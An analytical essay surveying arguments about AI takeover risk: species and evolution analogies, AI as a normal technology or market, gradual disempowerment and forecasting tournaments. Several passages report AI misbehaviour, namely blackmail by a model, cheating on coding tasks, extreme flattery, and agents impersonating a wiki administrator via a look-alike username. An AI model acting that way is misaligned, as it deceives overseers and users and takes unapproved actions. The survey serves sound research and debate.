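In his October 2025 speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) went further and called AI "a real and mysterious creature". He said afterwards that his view did not depend on AI being sentient. He was afraid of something very complex inside the systems that nobody can fully explain or predict. "Creature" is therefore a metaphor for unpredictability. In Lohn's terms, unpredictability is a reason to report more ignorance, but it doesn't make catastrophe more likely than safety.

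### How high an estimate the species comparison supports

Ngo's four premises together imply an AI takeover, so the risk estimate depends on how likely they are. Someone who gives each premise a 90% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, arrives at 66%, while someone who gives each 60% arrives at 13%. Comparisons with gorillas and mammoths can't settle this disagreement, because animal history provides little evidence about whether AI systems will have long-term goals or whether those goals will clash with human ones.

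Some of the best-known people who use the comparison don't rely on it that heavily. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a quick way to make an idea vivid when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. Russell pairs the gorilla problem with a proposal to build machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from human behaviour. Gorillas had no such option because they didn't design humans. However, some of the concerned participants in the 2023 study treated past extinctions as evidence in their own right.

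The comparison would be much weaker if AI agents became more capable and independent but kept accepting correction and shutdown, even when they had a real chance to resist. It would be stronger if agents resisted more as they became more capable. Obedience from systems too weak to resist counts less against the comparison, because the fourth premise is about strong systems.

### How training resembles natural selection

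Ngo's third premise, that AI systems' goals will conflict with ours by default, needs support from an argument other than the gorilla comparison. The evolution analogy is the best-known attempt to provide it.

An AI model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, which nobody sets by hand. In *gradient descent*, the standard training method, a computer calculates how the model's score on some examples would change if each weight were slightly different. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many times. Natural selection also makes many small changes without a designer, as genes that help their carriers leave more descendants become more common. Both processes act on what a creature or model does, so what it wants matters only through its effect on behaviour.

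Yudkowsky and Soares make the comparison central to a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The economist Robin Hanson summarised it on his blog in Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. His summary gives the examples of ice cream, the sweetener sucralose and sex with contraception, all of which would have been very hard to predict from knowing how natural selection works. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

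1. Natural selection favoured humans for passing on their genes.
2. Humans nevertheless came to want other things, and now pursue them in ways that do nothing for their genes.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in whatever respects produced this result.
4. So powerful AI systems will want things that nobody intended or could have predicted, and human survival is very unlikely to be among them.

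### Did humans really depart from what evolution favoured?

Critics have disputed even the first two steps. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that evolution never had one fixed target. Developers who train a model to classify pictures, by contrast, apply the same standard throughout, so the model should be much more likely to do what they selected it for. The argument fits picture classifiers well, but it fits less well for AI agents that learn by trial and error against one another, because what counts as good play keeps changing.

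Others say that humans, who number more than eight billion, have done very well by evolution's standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* makes this argument. *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* calls humans "weirdly aligned" with natural selection, using *aligned* as it is used for AI systems, to mean that they want what the process was supposed to make them want.

In *A lot of people want kids*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares respond that sperm banks have to pay their donors, most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, and birth rates are falling. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different machinery, which prevents every illness and changes nothing else about the child. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that people care about children and not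 genes.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) says this example confuses two meanings of "gene". Biologists use the word for both a stretch of DNA and a unit of heredity, and natural selection acts on units of heredity. If it favoured quantity of DNA, animals would fill their cells with spare copies, which would hardly burden them. Parents who passed on their traits in a material other than DNA would still be doing what selection favours.

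That seems right about biology, but it doesn't show that people want what selection favours. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks readers whether they weigh a decision by how many descendants it would bring them and their relatives, and hardly anyone does. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* includes the similar reply that individuals don't single-mindedly promote their own genes, however numerous the species has become.

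Both sides can find support in the fact that humans reproduce far more than they would by chance and far less than they could. If AI systems cared about people as much as people care about reproduction, they would have some concern for us, but it might not be the kind we'd choose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such systems to invent things that are to friendliness what birth control is to reproduction, while a more hopeful reader could note that most people still want children.

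### Genomes and weights

Most of the dispute is about the third step. The AI researcher Quintin Pope set out the main objection in Pope (2023), *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, which matches the parts of human learning with the parts of AI training:

| What it does | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
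| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Temporary values the model computes for each input |

Gradient descent changes a model's weights directly, whereas natural selection changes the genome and has very little direct effect on the connections in a brain, which each person has to build afresh. Ancient and modern humans are therefore like two models trained from scratch on different data, rather than one model trained in one setting and released into another. Two such models will usually differ more than a single model does in two settings, so Pope concludes that the analogy makes AI look less predictable than it is. On this account, people like ice cream because they ate some and their brains rewarded them for it, which is the expected effect of a reward.

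Barnett and colleagues make the same objection and suggest comparing AI training with a human upbringing instead. A child raised in a culture where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral will very probably think so too. But plenty of children reject what their parents taught them, so the comparison doesn't imply that training gives perfect control.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope also argued that evolution gives no reason to expect a "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when AI abilities leap ahead and the methods that kept AI well behaved stop working. People who expect one often cite how quickly human abilities took off after millions of years of slow evolution. Pope attributes that take-off to culture. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, and for most of evolutionary history almost all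 of that learning was lost at death. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of it, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't discard learning on anything like this scale, so Pope sees no comparable source of sudden gains for AI.

Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. The company's cars explode, but he argues that other carmakers have nothing to learn from that. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every argument from a reference class, because the causes are never quite the same. Pope answered in the comments that the clowns illustrate a case where the causes are completely different.

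Pope has the stronger argument in this exchange if his account of the human take-off is correct, but that account is open to dispute. Many animals passed on some learning by imitation before humans did, so humans may not have escaped the bottleneck as suddenly as he suggests. Pope also accepts that AI could take off for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that this has begun.

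Yudkowsky and Soares agree that genomes and weights differ, but they think the difference makes kind AI less likely. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on the book's website, they say the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far too little for a complete guide to when lying is useful. Early humans needed to look like good friends, and the simplest way for so few genes to produce that appearance was to make people who really were good friends. Gradient descent can give a model enormous numbers of separate conversational habits, so the model can sound friendly everywhere without being friendly. A model can also predict what people will say without sharing their state, as when it predicts a drunk person's words without getting drunk.

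Pope sees no particular reason to think that gradient descent favours simple solutions less than evolution does. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it does, though, they have weakened their own precedent, because their prediction then rests mainly on a claim about how gradient descent works rather than on what happened to humans. Researchers can test that claim on AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise using biological analogies with care.

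*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training an AI to breeding dogs. Breeders choose which behaviour to reward, as AI developers do, and over about ten thousand years they turned wolves into dogs, which have lower levels of stress hormones and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Most breeds that attack people unprompted were bred for aggression. Gradient descent should shape behaviour even more effectively than breeding, because it adjusts every weight and doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation. Even under this optimistic comparison, a superintelligent dog might love its owners and still replace humanity with better ones.

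### What AI models themselves show

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the more basic objection that researchers no longer need a loose comparison with evolution, because they can now study how actual AI models behave in situations they weren't trained on. In the same way, the fact that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties helps you guess how bad the next war will be, but it is useless as evidence about the war between Russia and Ukraine, because people have direct information about that one. The comparison with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, when nobody had anything like today's models to examine. The post accepts only the weaker claim that a process which selects for something *can* produce a creature that wants something else.

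A defender in the comments restated the argument without evolution. You can train a huge network until it scores well without learning how it does so, which means you can't confidently predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. In this version, human evolution is one of several examples of the problem. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist treats evolution as special because it is the only example we have of an optimising process producing a general intelligence.

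Evidence from AI models hasn't settled the matter, partly because the two sides describe it differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases they think show "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extreme flattery by ChatGPT, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, that Hitler was a person, and that such behaviour is rare in AI models.

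Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could refute. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond that you could say the same of someone who brings biscuits to the office, who might conceivably be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is poor in one respect, because we know a great deal about what other humans are like inside. But the complaint is still reasonable, because if bad behaviour by an AI is evidence for the theory, good behaviour should be at least weak evidence against it.

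It should count against the evolution argument if a model keeps the values its developers intended in situations very unlike its training, including when it has power and believes that nobody is watching. If this kept happening as models grew more capable, step 4 would look wrong. Strange aims that persist across settings and have no obvious source in human text would support the argument. *Selective breeding* mentions a result that is awkward for optimists, called emergent misalignment. Training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly much more widely, whereas humans rarely change so much after a few rewards.

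Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog recently disagreed even about present-day models. Bentham's Bulldog had written that existing models are nice and friendly. Harms, citing Grok and others, replied that no existing AI is aligned and that most look friendly only because they are too weak to do real harm. Bentham's Bulldog then conceded that the models were better described as not "agentic" than as nice, meaning that they did little on their own initiative. If that is right, much of the reassuring evidence comes from models that had little occasion to misbehave.

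### How much the evolution argument adds to an estimate

Bentham's Bulldog lists five things that could prevent extinction or loss of control through misaligned AI, and puts the risk at 2.6%. The table shows how that estimate would change if the evolution argument were correct. Each probability assumes that everything above it in the table has failed. The first column of figures is from Bentham's Bulldog, and the other two change only the probabilities that the evolution argument would lower.

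| What could prevent catastrophe | Original estimate | If ordinary training always fails | If every alignment method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds such AI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Better alignment methods make it safe | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| People see warning signs and shut it down | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 20% | 20% |
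| **Probability of catastrophe** | **2.6%** | **8.6%** | **28.8%** |

Accepting the argument in its strongest form multiplies this estimate by about eleven, but the result is still far below the 95% or more that Yudkowsky gives. Even if we assume somebody builds such AI, the last column rises only to 32%. The rest of the gap depends on whether people would get a warning in time and whether they could win, and we can't infer either from the history of human desires.

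Harms also thinks that if ordinary training fails, we have learned that the problem is hard, so the original calculation should lower the chance that better methods will work. Harms adds that the calculation leaves out other routes to disaster, such as someone using an obedient AI to kill people, which Bentham's Bulldog separately gives an 8% chance.

Rejecting the analogy doesn't lead people to estimate zero risk either. Pope estimated around 5% in 2023. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who was disappointed by the book's arguments, gives 1–10% for existential risk from AI in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*.

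Critics and defenders disagree about whether the analogy is meant as a premise. *Selective breeding* calls it the book's primary argument, and Bentham's Bulldog complained that the book relied on it instead of giving detailed reasons. Harms reads the same chapter as a set of simple arguments followed by a long illustration for readers new to the subject, though he grants that the main text doesn't work through all the differences between evolution and training. He says the book's authors are pessimistic because they spent years looking for solutions and didn't find any, and that a non-expert who finishes the book equally pessimistic has made a mistake.

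## AI as a tool, a normal technology or a market

Many people who doubt that AI will destroy humanity compare it with nonliving things. Some see it as a tool, which either does what its users want or breaks. Others compare it with electricity, which took decades to change almost everything, or with a market, which coordinates millions of people without having a mind. People who make these comparisons usually give low estimates of the probability of AI takeover, though some of them are very worried about something else.

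### A tool that people can switch off

People who hold the strong form of the tool view believe that AI has no goals of its own. They argue that it therefore has no reason to seek power or resist being switched off, so if it malfunctions, someone can stop it and repair it. The idea of an AI takeover makes little sense to them.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes current generative models as narrow, statistically trained artefacts without the properties that would make a catastrophe plausible, and argues that talk of existential risk distracts people from the growing power of a few technology companies. Someone who agrees should put the risk of takeover by present systems near zero. The argument applies much less to later systems, which may have properties that today's lack.

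How well the tool metaphor fits AI also depends on what counts as a goal. A chess program blocks moves that would beat it, even though it doesn't want to win in the way a person does. For safety, whether a system keeps working towards a result when something gets in its way matters more than whether it wants anything.

AI agents, which are models that can operate a computer and carry out many steps by themselves, now run for days at a time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on a research question. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their research was poor.

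Agents have also used methods that nobody approved. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on their tasks. They also posed as one of the site's administrators, with a username in which a Cyrillic letter replaced a near-identical Latin one.

Moody nevertheless considers "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. That seems fair about the agents' aims, since they were working on tasks people had given them. LeCun said much the same about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But unlike a drill, an AI agent can choose its own means, so it can do harm while pursuing someone else's goal. The strong tool framing leaves this out.

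The off switch is still an advantage, and nothing in the wiki incident suggests that agents could withstand a determined effort to shut them down. But it works only if someone notices the problem in time and is willing to lose whatever the system was doing. Accepting that loss becomes harder once a company relies on agents to run its payroll or a power station.

Even an AI that is only a tool and obeys perfectly could be very dangerous, for example if a terrorist asked it to design a plague. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He says many people find a rogue AI implausible and mistakenly dismiss existential risk as a whole.

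A reader who accepted Bentham's Bulldog's estimates but later came to believe that AI is only a tool would drop the 2.6% risk from misaligned AI and keep the 8% risk from people using an obedient AI to kill.

### Why adoption could take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also call AI a tool, but they argue that it stays one because people decide what to let it do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that capable systems must therefore gain power. They think people can keep deciding what AI is allowed to do without drastic new laws or technical breakthroughs.

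"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI will change society at the speed of the people and organisations using it. The word doesn't mean minor, since the paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal. It separates the *invention* of new AI methods from *innovation*, which turns methods into products, and from *adoption*, when people start using those products. Invention can be very fast while the other two remain slow.

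People who see AI as a normal technology use electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but a great deal once they had rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required different ways of hiring, training and managing workers.

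Safety also slows progress. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but took more than two decades, because a car that makes a mistake can kill someone. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra divides this delay into two parts. Developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system is still learning.

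If AI spreads this slowly, people have time to notice problems while they are small. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important. An AI would have to pass many such tests before it could turn the whole world into paperclips.

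A deceptive AI system might pass every test and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to detect deception. They would also put many defences outside the model. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, they recommend better email filters and browser protections, because the information available to the model doesn't show whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud. The same filters would help whether the sender was a criminal or a misaligned AI.

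### A risk without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate p(doom), and they think such estimates shouldn't be a basis for policy. They see no useful reference class for AI catastrophe, like the past accidents an insurer can use, and no precise model of it, like the rules that let a poker player calculate the odds.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. Its example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. The paper contrasts this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from events that haven't happened yet.

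This resembles Lohn's distinction between ignorance and randomness. It is a good reason to do more research, but a weaker reason to avoid giving a number in the meantime. The astronomers estimated a 2% chance of an asteroid impact while they were still ignorant, and that estimate was worth taking seriously. However, they had an excellent model of how asteroids move, and nobody has a comparable model for AI.

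The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the contrast between forecasting AI risk and forecasting nuclear war. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. They point out that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. They concede that AI is harder to forecast, but they see this as a difference of degree.

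Their other example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute between "growthers", who extrapolated the rise in cases, and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world seldom changes so fast. The growthers were right, but one famous case doesn't show how often they are right, and Cowen noted that base-rate thinking often does better than expert judgement. The AI Futures Project mentions a possible counterexample, the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. Its members object to people who are very uncertain about a danger and then act as if they were sure it didn't exist, but they don't claim that every speculative danger is likely.

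### Why others expect faster change

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions. Hospitals, for example, have been slow to adopt AI tools that predict sepsis, because each tool requires meetings, contracts and staff training. Meanwhile, doctors have started asking chatbots for advice on their own. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption.

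The scenario also requires far fewer people to adopt AI than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument assumes. It depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation of how they use their own models, and their staff are as good at using AI as anyone. A company could therefore automate its research while most manufacturers were still deciding what to buy. This is probably the best argument for the scenario, because we can learn little from the history of electricity about a technology whose most important early users are the companies that make it.

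They also doubt that real-world learning must take so long. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns from data, and AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need less time. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the teenager already has about 16 years of experience of the physical world, and that drug trials would take years even if AI learned perfectly.

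The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit of what is possible in both. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level, since people have repeatedly improved on what looked like the best possible performance. The prediction about persuasion is harder to test than it sounds. A chatbot that raised a lot of money for charity wouldn't refute it, because people often give willingly.

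Finally, they disagree about whether people could control a very capable AI with different goals from their own. The AI Futures Project compares relying on ordinary security measures to using an encrypted website to protect yourself from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Encryption stops common criminals, but a spy agency determined to get your data would find another way. Intelligence services therefore work hard to check that their own agents are loyal, and the group wants AI developers to do the same with their AIs. The comparison assumes an AI with a spy agency's skill and resources. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly aim to keep any AI from getting those resources, so the comparison is a strong objection only if they fail.

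### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until *strong AGI* arrived, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret, rapid increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade.

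The remaining disputes were about what happens later:

- **How strong AGI could arise.** Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build it in a laboratory, because it needs a long process of feedback from the real world. The *AI 2027* authors expect it to follow soon after AI automates AI research. Their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035.
- **What test scores show.** Everyone expected AI to beat experts on most existing tests within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system could do so and still be bad at the job, and they expect humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The others think the gap is smaller.
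- **Whether control is enough.** Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on monitoring AI and limiting its access. The *AI 2027* authors think this works for weak systems but will fail once AI is much more capable than people, so that the AI itself must be trustworthy.

The two groups agreed about the near future and disagreed about the distant one. We would expect this pattern if worldviews caused much of the disagreement, but ordinary extrapolation would also produce it. Two people who differ slightly about the rate of growth will make similar forecasts for next year and very different ones for 2050.

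Some of the shared forecasts are already out of date. The statement predicted that before strong AGI, AI would remain mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long periods. Eight months later, Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked for six days. Eli Lifland, who had the latest of the three median dates, now belongs to the group that expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down.

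### When AI does AI research

*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that it might speed up the invention of new methods without limit, but thought a gradual increase in automation more likely. They also argued that recursive self-improvement wouldn't change their overall view of AI much, because the benefits and risks come mainly from using AI.

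By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were giving recursive self-improvement a more prominent place. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) announced a new research organisation whose first question is how to measure progress towards it. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and want early warning of the possible effects. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly those effects arrive, and think institutions need serious reform. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they would ask how to make the trials faster.

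They doubt that AI is close to fully automating research because they see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. Kirgis and colleagues tested this by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents each wrote a paper, and the researchers who had spent months on the same questions reviewed and rejected both.

According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post by members of the team, the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but soon dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their work, they added caveats and carried on.

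Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. The team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that self-improvement will lead to superintelligence. The study is better evidence of how agents failed in mid-2026 than of how long those failures will last.

How much such failures would slow AI down is partly a matter of arithmetic. The post mentions Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If AI makes a share *p* of research *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

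overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

For parts that become 100 times faster, this gives:

| Share of research that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

If AI can automate 50% of research, the other half still takes as long as before, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a hundredfold gain achieves little. If it can automate 99%, the same gain would shorten a decade of progress to about ten weeks. Two people could therefore agree about how good AI is at engineering and still expect very different futures, because they disagree about whether the last few percent of research can be automated. The share that AI can automate can also change as agents improve or researchers choose projects that suit the agents.

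METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled doesn't settle this. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. On those figures, AI assistance alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, it could have done this by eliminating about 44% of research time, while people did the rest at their usual pace. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic, which commissioned it, removed the evidence that METR found most useful.

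*AI 2027* would predict that the speed-up grows as agents take over the remaining work. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it to level off when it reaches limits that AI can't quickly remove, such as a shortage of chips or the need for real-world experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls full self-improvement "not inevitable" but says it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

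### AI as something like a market

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that these models are much more like markets than like a new kind of creature. A market condenses what millions of people know and want into prices, so a baker can respond to the price of flour without knowing anything about the harvest. A model similarly summarises an enormous amount of human writing. Someone who asks it for help with a job application is indirectly using the work of thousands of earlier applicants.

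On this view, it is a mistake to ask when a model will start wanting things. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, two of the four authors, repeat the point in *AI as Social Technology*, arguing that anyone who expects large models to become agents with their own motives has put them in the wrong category. People also talk about markets and states as if they had intentions, because stories about characters are easier to follow than stories about systems.

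The comparison rules out one route to catastrophe but doesn't imply that AI is harmless. Printing helped bring about the French Revolution. Central banks reduced the economy to a few key figures and paid too little attention to housing, which contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Farrell and colleagues expect similar disputes over who profits from AI, who loses work and whether culture becomes more uniform. They don't give a probability of extinction or any basis for calculating one.

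The main weakness of their account is that it describes models that produce text and images, while companies now build agents out of those models. An agent can do things a price can't, such as log in to a wiki under a false name. Farrell and colleagues accept that future AI systems might be more like intelligent agents, but say that large models are not such systems and that making them bigger won't change this. Agents that work for days towards a goal make that distinction harder to draw, even if a person set the goal.

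The economist Robin Hanson finds economics reassuring even if AI systems do act for themselves. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that a single AI system was unlikely to get far ahead of the others, because useful improvements come from many places and spread through trade and imitation. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster without any single farm or factory taking over the world. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagined computer copies of human brains doing nearly all the work, in an economy that doubles in size every month or so. People could no longer earn a living by working, but those who owned shares or land would become rich. Hanson expects property and law to protect these owners, because the machines would need both to deal with one another.

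### How people could lose control of an economy

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also treat AI as part of an economy, and they are alarmed. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't work without people.

They use coffee as an example. You can buy a cup because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and you have money to spend because someone needs your work too. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, by default the money stops going to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want.

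Governments could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, but a state that relies on those taxes depends much less on its citizens and so has less reason to listen to them. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Each change makes the others harder to resist, and none of them requires an AI to deceive anyone or plan a takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford food or land because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain comfortable but control less and less of what happens. People could easily overlook the second, as an invented example shows. Suppose people control 99% of an economy's spending and AI systems control 1%. If people's spending grows by 3% a year and the AI systems' spending grows by 20%, then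 after 30 years people spend 2.4 times as much as they did at the start but control only half of the total. After 50 years, they spend more than four times as much but control less than 5%.

Whether gradual disempowerment counts as doom depends on the definition. Kulveit and colleagues call a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe even if living standards do not fall, though they think it could also lead to extinction. A forecaster could be nearly certain of gradual disempowerment and still agree with the expert panel's 2% estimate, which covers only mass deaths.

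*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a serious gap because the process that weakens institutions could also disrupt the investment, power supplies and chip factories that AI needs. Narayanan and Kapoor share many of the worries about inequality and concentrated power, but they think these risks are unlikely to be existential.

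Hanson describes almost the same future as Kulveit and colleagues, in which machines do most of the work, the economy grows quickly and no single AI seizes power. They disagree about whether people could keep their property and rights once nobody needed their labour. History gives some support to Hanson's view that they could, since many families have lived for generations on inherited wealth. But those families lived in states that still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even so, governments have often seized property.

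### Does competition reward keeping AI under control?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour human control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. Kulveit and colleagues expect the opposite, that companies which insist on close human oversight will be slower than their rivals and may go out of business.

Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of competition both rewarding and discouraging caution. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after lax attention to safety. In social media, competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the difference is how easily people can trace the harm. It is clear whose car hit someone, but researchers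 argue for years about whether an app has made teenagers unhappier.

If that explanation is right, competition should keep AI under control where failures are sudden and obvious, but do much less where harm is slow and hard to trace to any one cause. Gradual disempowerment is an extreme case of such slow harm. So someone could trust the market to prevent dramatic AI accidents and still expect it to make the loss of human influence more likely.

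Labour's share of national income would be useful to track. If it stays near 60% while AI becomes much more capable, people are probably moving into new work, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe has hardly begun. If it falls a long way, governments may or may not go on protecting people they no longer depend on. Decades of secure property and fair elections after such a fall would support Hanson, while new limits on voting or welfare in the countries where labour's share fell most would support Kulveit and colleagues.

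## The 2022 forecasting tournament with persuasion stages

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Experts and superforecasters answered the same precisely worded questions and had months to share what they knew. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups should have finished close together if definitions or missing information had caused most of the disagreement about AI risk.

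### How the tournament worked

Eighty participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change, and 89 were superforecasters. (A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps the two numbers, but its own tables include 88 superforecasters.) The economist Ezra Karger, the tournament's lead author, described its four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024):

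1. Everyone made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams of superforecasters, and experts in teams of experts. Everyone could then revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to deal with each other's arguments.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

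Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. As with the expert panel's question, an AI takeover that left most people alive would count as neither.

The organisers set money aside to reward accurate forecasts on questions they could check in 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do this for questions about 2100, so they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other participants will say. Participants also gave their own opinions on these questions, with no reward for accuracy, and the published estimates are mainly those opinions. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash.

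### How AI compared with other dangers

The table combines medians from Hadshar's post and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, including its comments. In rows about a single danger, the experts are specialists in that danger, so the 3% for AI is the median forecast of only 29 people.

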